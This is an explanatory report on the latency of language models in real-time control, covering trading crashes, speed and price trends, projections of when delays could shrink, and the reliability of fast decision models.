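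In one 14-second period, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then the Chicago exchange's safety system automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. No language model took part, and each program was simple and worked as designed. The danger came from the programs reacting to one another faster than anyone could follow. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra would have had time for one short answer during the pause. At high effort, it would have been too slow to answer during either the pause or the 14 seconds before it.

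Slow agents can also make a crash worse if many of them react in the same way. Wang and Saxena measured how three language models responded to falling prices, then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that behaved like the models. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at a different moment from the others. In a crash modelled on the one in 2010, the price fell by 9.2% without the agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents that tended to sell when prices fell.

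The simulated market had a single, thinly traded share, so the same number of agents would have far less effect on a large company's share price. But the number of real agents is growing, and the trading app Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026. In the simulation, the agents no longer deepened the crash when a simple program, which didn't have to wait for a language model to answer, froze new orders after a sharp fall or enforced strict limits on each agent's losses.

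## Trends and forecasts of when the delay will shrink

Since 2023, language models have become much faster at producing answers of a given quality, so a control loop that needs only the judgement GPT-4 had in 2023 can get it with less delay each year. But the strongest model available often takes longer to answer than its predecessors did, because companies have used much of the gain from better chips and software to run models that reason for longer.

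### Speed at a fixed level of ability

In *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, a talk from June 2025, Cameron, co-founder of Artificial Analysis, which has timed models for several years, said that GPT-4 wrote about 40 tokens per second in 2023. At the time of the talk, customers could get output of the same quality at more than 300. That is a 7.5-fold rise, or 2.9 doublings, so the time to write a token halved roughly every six to nine months. The range reflects that Cameron did not say which month of 2023 he meant. Eight months is a reasonable middle value, though it comes from two points and one level of ability.

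Cameron attributes the sevenfold speedup to smaller models, models that use fewer of their weights for each token, better software and new chips. GPT-4 itself did not become seven times faster, so most of the people who benefited must have switched to a different model.

The amount of reasoning needed for a given result has fallen faster still, at least in one comparison. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used 43 million tokens and got about 27% right. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort got the same score with 5 million. At that pace the number of tokens halves every 2.6 months, but one pair of models on one test is too little evidence to tell whether the pace is typical.

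No comparable halving time exists for the wait before the first token. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts output speed and minutes per task for models above fixed levels of ability, but does not chart that wait separately. The wait also varies between providers of the same model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed waits of 0.91 to 1.65 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning across four providers. Switching from the slowest to the fastest would shorten the wait about as much as seven months of progress at the eight-month halving rate.

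Two things can distort these trends. First, a provider may slow a model down after launch as more customers arrive. A comment under *What will GPT-2030 look like* reports that GPT-4's November 2023 version wrote about 50 tokens per second shortly after release and about 20 later. Second, Artificial Analysis has changed its definition of output speed to include the wait for the first token. This lowers the speed for a 500-token answer from Claude Opus 4.5 from 48 tokens per second to 43, although the service is unchanged.

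### Why price and capacity are poor guides

Data on prices are much better than data on latency, but price trends are a poor guide to when the latency problem will end. In Cameron's figures, the price of GPT-4-level output fell more than 100-fold between mid-2023 and mid-2025, while its speed rose 7.5-fold. A forecaster who used the price trend to predict speed would have expected the delay to halve about every three and a half months.

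Prices can fall without any change in delay if a provider serves more people on each chip. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed at which one user receives it. For example, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 costs six times the normal price and runs at 2.5 times the normal speed, according to the company's figure quoted by Willison. Studies of price trends often track the cheapest service, which may not be fast. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, for instance, uses the lowest price that any provider charges for each open model.

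Estimates of the price trend also vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a figure of 3.22-fold a year for open models, excluding hardware improvements (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75), with the caveat that it comes from a small set of models over a short period. Hardware improves more slowly, with chip performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

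The world's total capacity for running models can also grow without making any single answer faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that this capacity more than triples each year.

| Trend | What it measures | Rate | Halving or doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing speed at GPT-4 level, 2023–2025 | delay | 7.5-fold in about two years | 6 to 9 months |
| Reasoning tokens for the same mathematics score, 2025 | delay | 8.6-fold in eight months | 2.6 months |
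| Price of fixed performance | price | 9-fold to 900-fold a year | 1 to 4 months |
| The same for open models, without hardware gains | price | 3.22-fold a year | 7 months (4 to 19) |
| Chip performance per dollar | price | 1.49-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| World capacity for running models | capacity | over 3-fold a year | under 8 months |

### Why the strongest models have not become quicker

The strongest models write at almost the same speed as those of three years ago. GPT-4 wrote about 40 tokens per second in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra writes 45 to 49. But models now write far more text. Cameron reports that GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning, wrote 7 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' set of tests, while the reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 72 million and 130 million.

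The effect on waiting time is easiest to see for an answer of fixed length. Cameron's response times are for 500 tokens of output and include reasoning time, according to AI Engineer (2025), which organised his talk. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* gives the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which covers only the thinking before the answer. The figures for GPT-6 Astra combine the wait for the first answer token with the output speed.

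| Model | Released | Reasoning | Time for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | none | 4.7 s |
| o4-mini | 2025 | high effort | over 40 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | none | 11.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | maximum effort | over 146 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | lowest effort | about 14 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | maximum effort | about 211 s |

Even at its lowest effort, Astra takes about three times as long as GPT-4.1 did. It is also far more capable, so users are not necessarily worse off, but someone who always buys the best model at full effort has not had shorter waits as chips have become faster. If the time per token halves every eight months, a tenfold increase in tokens cancels more than two years of progress.

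Agents multiply the wait again because they make many requests in a row. In Cameron's example, an agent that makes 30 requests of ten seconds each needs five minutes. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) estimates that reasoning models use roughly 10 times as many tokens per answer and that agents make roughly 20 times as many requests per task. If the requests run one after another, offsetting both increases would take about five years at one halving every eight months. As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on Artificial Analysis' test of office projects and needed about 23 minutes per task.

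Customers don't have to use all this reasoning. Dubach found that raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to the highest added 52.6 seconds of waiting and only two points to its index score of 59. But companies compete for the top score, which increases spending on running frontier models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this cost rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year because the models are getting larger and reasoning for longer.

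Engineers also tune their systems for the work that brings in the most traffic rather than for control. Quilici and colleagues write that long jobs by software agents now dominate language model use. Their benchmark of such jobs has led to more than 70 improvements to widely used serving programs. These improvements speed up an hours-long coding session but may do little for a controller that sends 50 tokens and needs ten back immediately.

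### A projection from 2.3 seconds

A simple calculation turns a halving time into a date:

number of halvings = log₂(present delay ÷ required delay)

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) timed GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort in October 2026 as it chose the next action for agents in simulated homes, customer service and other settings. The median response time was 2.3 seconds. That time would have to halve log₂(2.3 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 4.5 times to reach 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough to avoid many collisions. It would have to halve about 17.8 times to reach the 10 microseconds that decide a race between trading firms.

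| Assumed trend | Halving time | 100 milliseconds | 10 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps getting shorter | 2.6 months | autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Writing keeps getting faster | 8 months | autumn 2029 | 2038 |
| Only chips improve | 1.7 years | mid-2034 | 2057 |

The last row is based on a price trend and is only a rough proxy for slow progress. If the halving time in the middle row were six months, the dates would move to early 2029 and 2035. If it were nine months, they would move to early 2030 and 2040.

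These dates are for the median answer from a model as good as GPT-6.1 Sol, not from the best model of the time. One answer in twenty took 5.8 seconds or longer, and bringing those down to 100 milliseconds would take another 11 months at the middle rate. In the live games of Pan and colleagues, the same model at the same effort needed about 19 seconds per answer, and starting from that figure would add three halvings, or two years.

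The assumption most likely to fail first is that every part of the delay shrinks together. Shorter reasoning saves only reasoning time, so the first row no longer applies once the model answers directly. Generating text faster does not reduce network delay. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) sent the same 40 requests to a remote decision model from two places, and the median answer took 139 milliseconds from one and 248 from the other. The 109-millisecond difference alone exceeds the whole 100-millisecond budget. A nearby data centre adds much less delay. With the 22 milliseconds of network delay in the braking tests of Sharma and colleagues, the rest of the delay would have to fall to 78 milliseconds, which would take only about three months longer than falling to 100.

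The dates projected for a 10-microsecond delay are not believable under any of the three trends. Light travels about two kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so the model would have to be within a kilometre of the exchange even if it computed its answer instantly. Communication between chips would also be too slow. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) and Epoch AI both identify the fixed delay of the links as a bottleneck, and at two microseconds per transfer, five transfers would take the full 10 microseconds.

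### How earlier forecasts of speed have held up

Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023) that language models in 2030 would process words five times as fast as people, with a range from half as fast to 20 times as fast. He assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second, so his central estimate is about 42 tokens per second and the top of his range is about 170.

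GPT-6 Astra generates 45 to 49 tokens per second, matching Steinhardt's central estimate for 2030 four years early. On specialised hardware, NVIDIA's Groq chips, Gemma 4 31B writes about 400 times as fast as he assumed a human thinks, which is far above his forecast range. But he was forecasting the leading model of 2030, and Gemma is far behind today's leading models.

Steinhardt's measure leaves out how many words the model needs, so the forecast was good for output speed but did not cover latency. At maximum effort, Astra writes about 9,000 tokens before it starts its answer. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would need 18 minutes to get through that much text. Astra takes more than three minutes, which is fast by this measure but too slow for a decision to brake.

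*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, assumes much higher speeds. In the scenario, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of its best model in September 2027, at about 50 times human thinking speed. A comment under *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* says that the scenario's compute forecast puts human thinking speed at about 13 tokens per second, so each copy would write about 650 tokens per second.

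Astra would have to become 14 times faster to reach that speed, which would take until the middle of 2029 if its delay halved every eight months. The scenario's speed forecast could still prove right. OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens per second for a specialised coding model in February 2026, and a company can run its best model faster for its own researchers than for its customers if it accepts a higher cost per token. So far, though, the most capable models have not run at such high speeds.

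Both forecasts were about research and office work. The AI copies in *AI 2027* write code and run experiments, and none of them has to react in time to avoid an obstacle.

### What current forecasts cover

The recent paper *Estimating no-CoT task completion time horizons* addresses a related question, how much a model can do when it has to answer at once. It measures tasks by the time they take a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time without writing out any reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). The paper's discussion reports that this length doubles every 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691, compared with every 182 days for models that may reason first.

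Direct answers are improving, but the gap between them and reasoned answers roughly doubles every year. One reader's rough estimate is that GPT-5.5 can handle about three-minute tasks without reasoning. If the trend held, models would reach one-hour tasks without reasoning in 4.4 years, with an uncertainty interval from two years to more than eight.

Readers also questioned the doubling time. Claude estimated many of the human times. When the researchers used only measured times, the doubling time barely changed, but its interval widened to 166–1,883 days. Only one task in the main trend takes a person more than half an hour. The researchers replied that the trend changes little when they add longer tasks or leave out any single benchmark. The discussion did not cover tasks that change while the model answers.

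Other writers discuss limits on speed without giving dates. In *LLMs can be faster*, the essayist Gwern argues that the speed of human thought is not a natural limit for machines of human ability, and suggests imagining something like a virtual-reality headset, which redraws its view of the world every ten milliseconds. This is a good argument about what physics allows, but Gwern doesn't say who would build such a system.

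No one appears to have published a forecast of when a language model will be able to run a real-time control loop. Such a forecast would have to specify the deadline, the share of answers that must arrive before it and the share of those that must be right. Existing forecasts predict prices, computing power, output speed or the length of tasks that models can complete. Accurate predictions of all four would still not be enough to determine when a language model will be able to steer a car in an emergency.

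### Whether the barrier will fall suddenly or gradually

Some evidence points to a sudden fall in the delay. If a model already has the skill and lacks only speed, a faster chip or a smaller copy of the model could make it useful within days. In the slowed games of *Gym-Anything-RT*, halving the delay twice raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 17% to 48%. Ordinary progress would take about 16 months to reduce the delay that much, but OpenAI could do it in a single step by moving the model to much faster hardware, if such hardware can hold it.

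Software changes can also shorten the delay. Li and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3.8-27B took a median of 947 milliseconds when it scored every available action in full. Eikos-27B, a version of the same model that names its choice with a single letter, took about 114 milliseconds, equivalent to three halvings of the delay. This change in how the program reads the answer did not reduce accuracy, which was 79.5% for Eikos-27B and 79.3% for the original.

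Such changes also spread quickly. Jev came out in September 2026, and by November *SO-Arena* could test 16 open decision models. At least five of the models in Li and colleagues' study are adaptations of Qwen3.8-27B, so developers could start from a capable model and only had to change how it answers. Fast models also exist for video. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), the median closed-loop decision took between 0.11 and 0.78 seconds on one data-centre GPU, including decoding the pictures and sound.

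The argument that the delay will shrink gradually starts with the mistakes these fast models make. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 88.4% of Li and colleagues' situations, nine percentage points more than Eikos. The researchers also asked each model factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked. When the six most accurate models chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 85%. A better camera or a clearer description of the scene would therefore prevent only a minority of the mistakes.

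Adding a second model as a backup may not help much. All 14 of the competent fast models chose the wrong action in the same 141 situations, despite having the facts. Independent errors would not have overlapped this way. A vote among three of these models would still have produced the wrong action in those situations.

Some kinds of mistake may become more common when developers optimise for quick decisions. In *S1Arena-MM*, a model that is talking has to decide whether to stop when the user makes a sound. The decision model Clef-Omni stopped in 77% of the conversations where the user had only murmured something like "mm-hm", while its underlying general model stopped in 17%.

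Typical speed is also a poor guide to reliability. On one decision in twenty, Eikos took at least 1.1 seconds, ten times its median, and Vega-27B took at least 3.8 seconds, 17 times its median. The longest inputs probably explain most of these delays, but an agent's history gets longer as it works.

A safety regulator would also object to models that run on someone else's servers. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 of Jev's decisions five days later, 3.7% of the answers had changed. That may be harmless in a customer-service program, but in a car it would mean that the system on the road was not quite the same as the one that passed the tests.

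After a system is approved, replacing older machines still takes years. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was already fast enough to work when Mercedes-Benz first sold it in 1995. US law did not require it in every new car until the 2012 model year, and millions of older cars still lacked it then. If cars last 15 years and every new one had a fast language model from 2030, about half the cars on the road would still be without one in 2037. Software updates shorten this wait only for cars whose computers can run the new model.

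The evidence for a sudden fall is strongest where a delay of a tenth of a second or more is acceptable and a mistake does little harm. A company that makes a game, a voice assistant or an agent for office software can switch to a faster model overnight, and switch back if it performs badly. The evidence for a gradual fall is strongest for cars, because a regulator or a court will ask for evidence from millions of miles of driving. In weapons, the delay could fall suddenly or gradually. Peacetime procurement is slow, but armies in Ukraine adopted drones with automatic guidance during the war without waiting for the kind of safety certification a car needs. A military that believes its opponent has a faster system may accept a higher error rate than any car company could.
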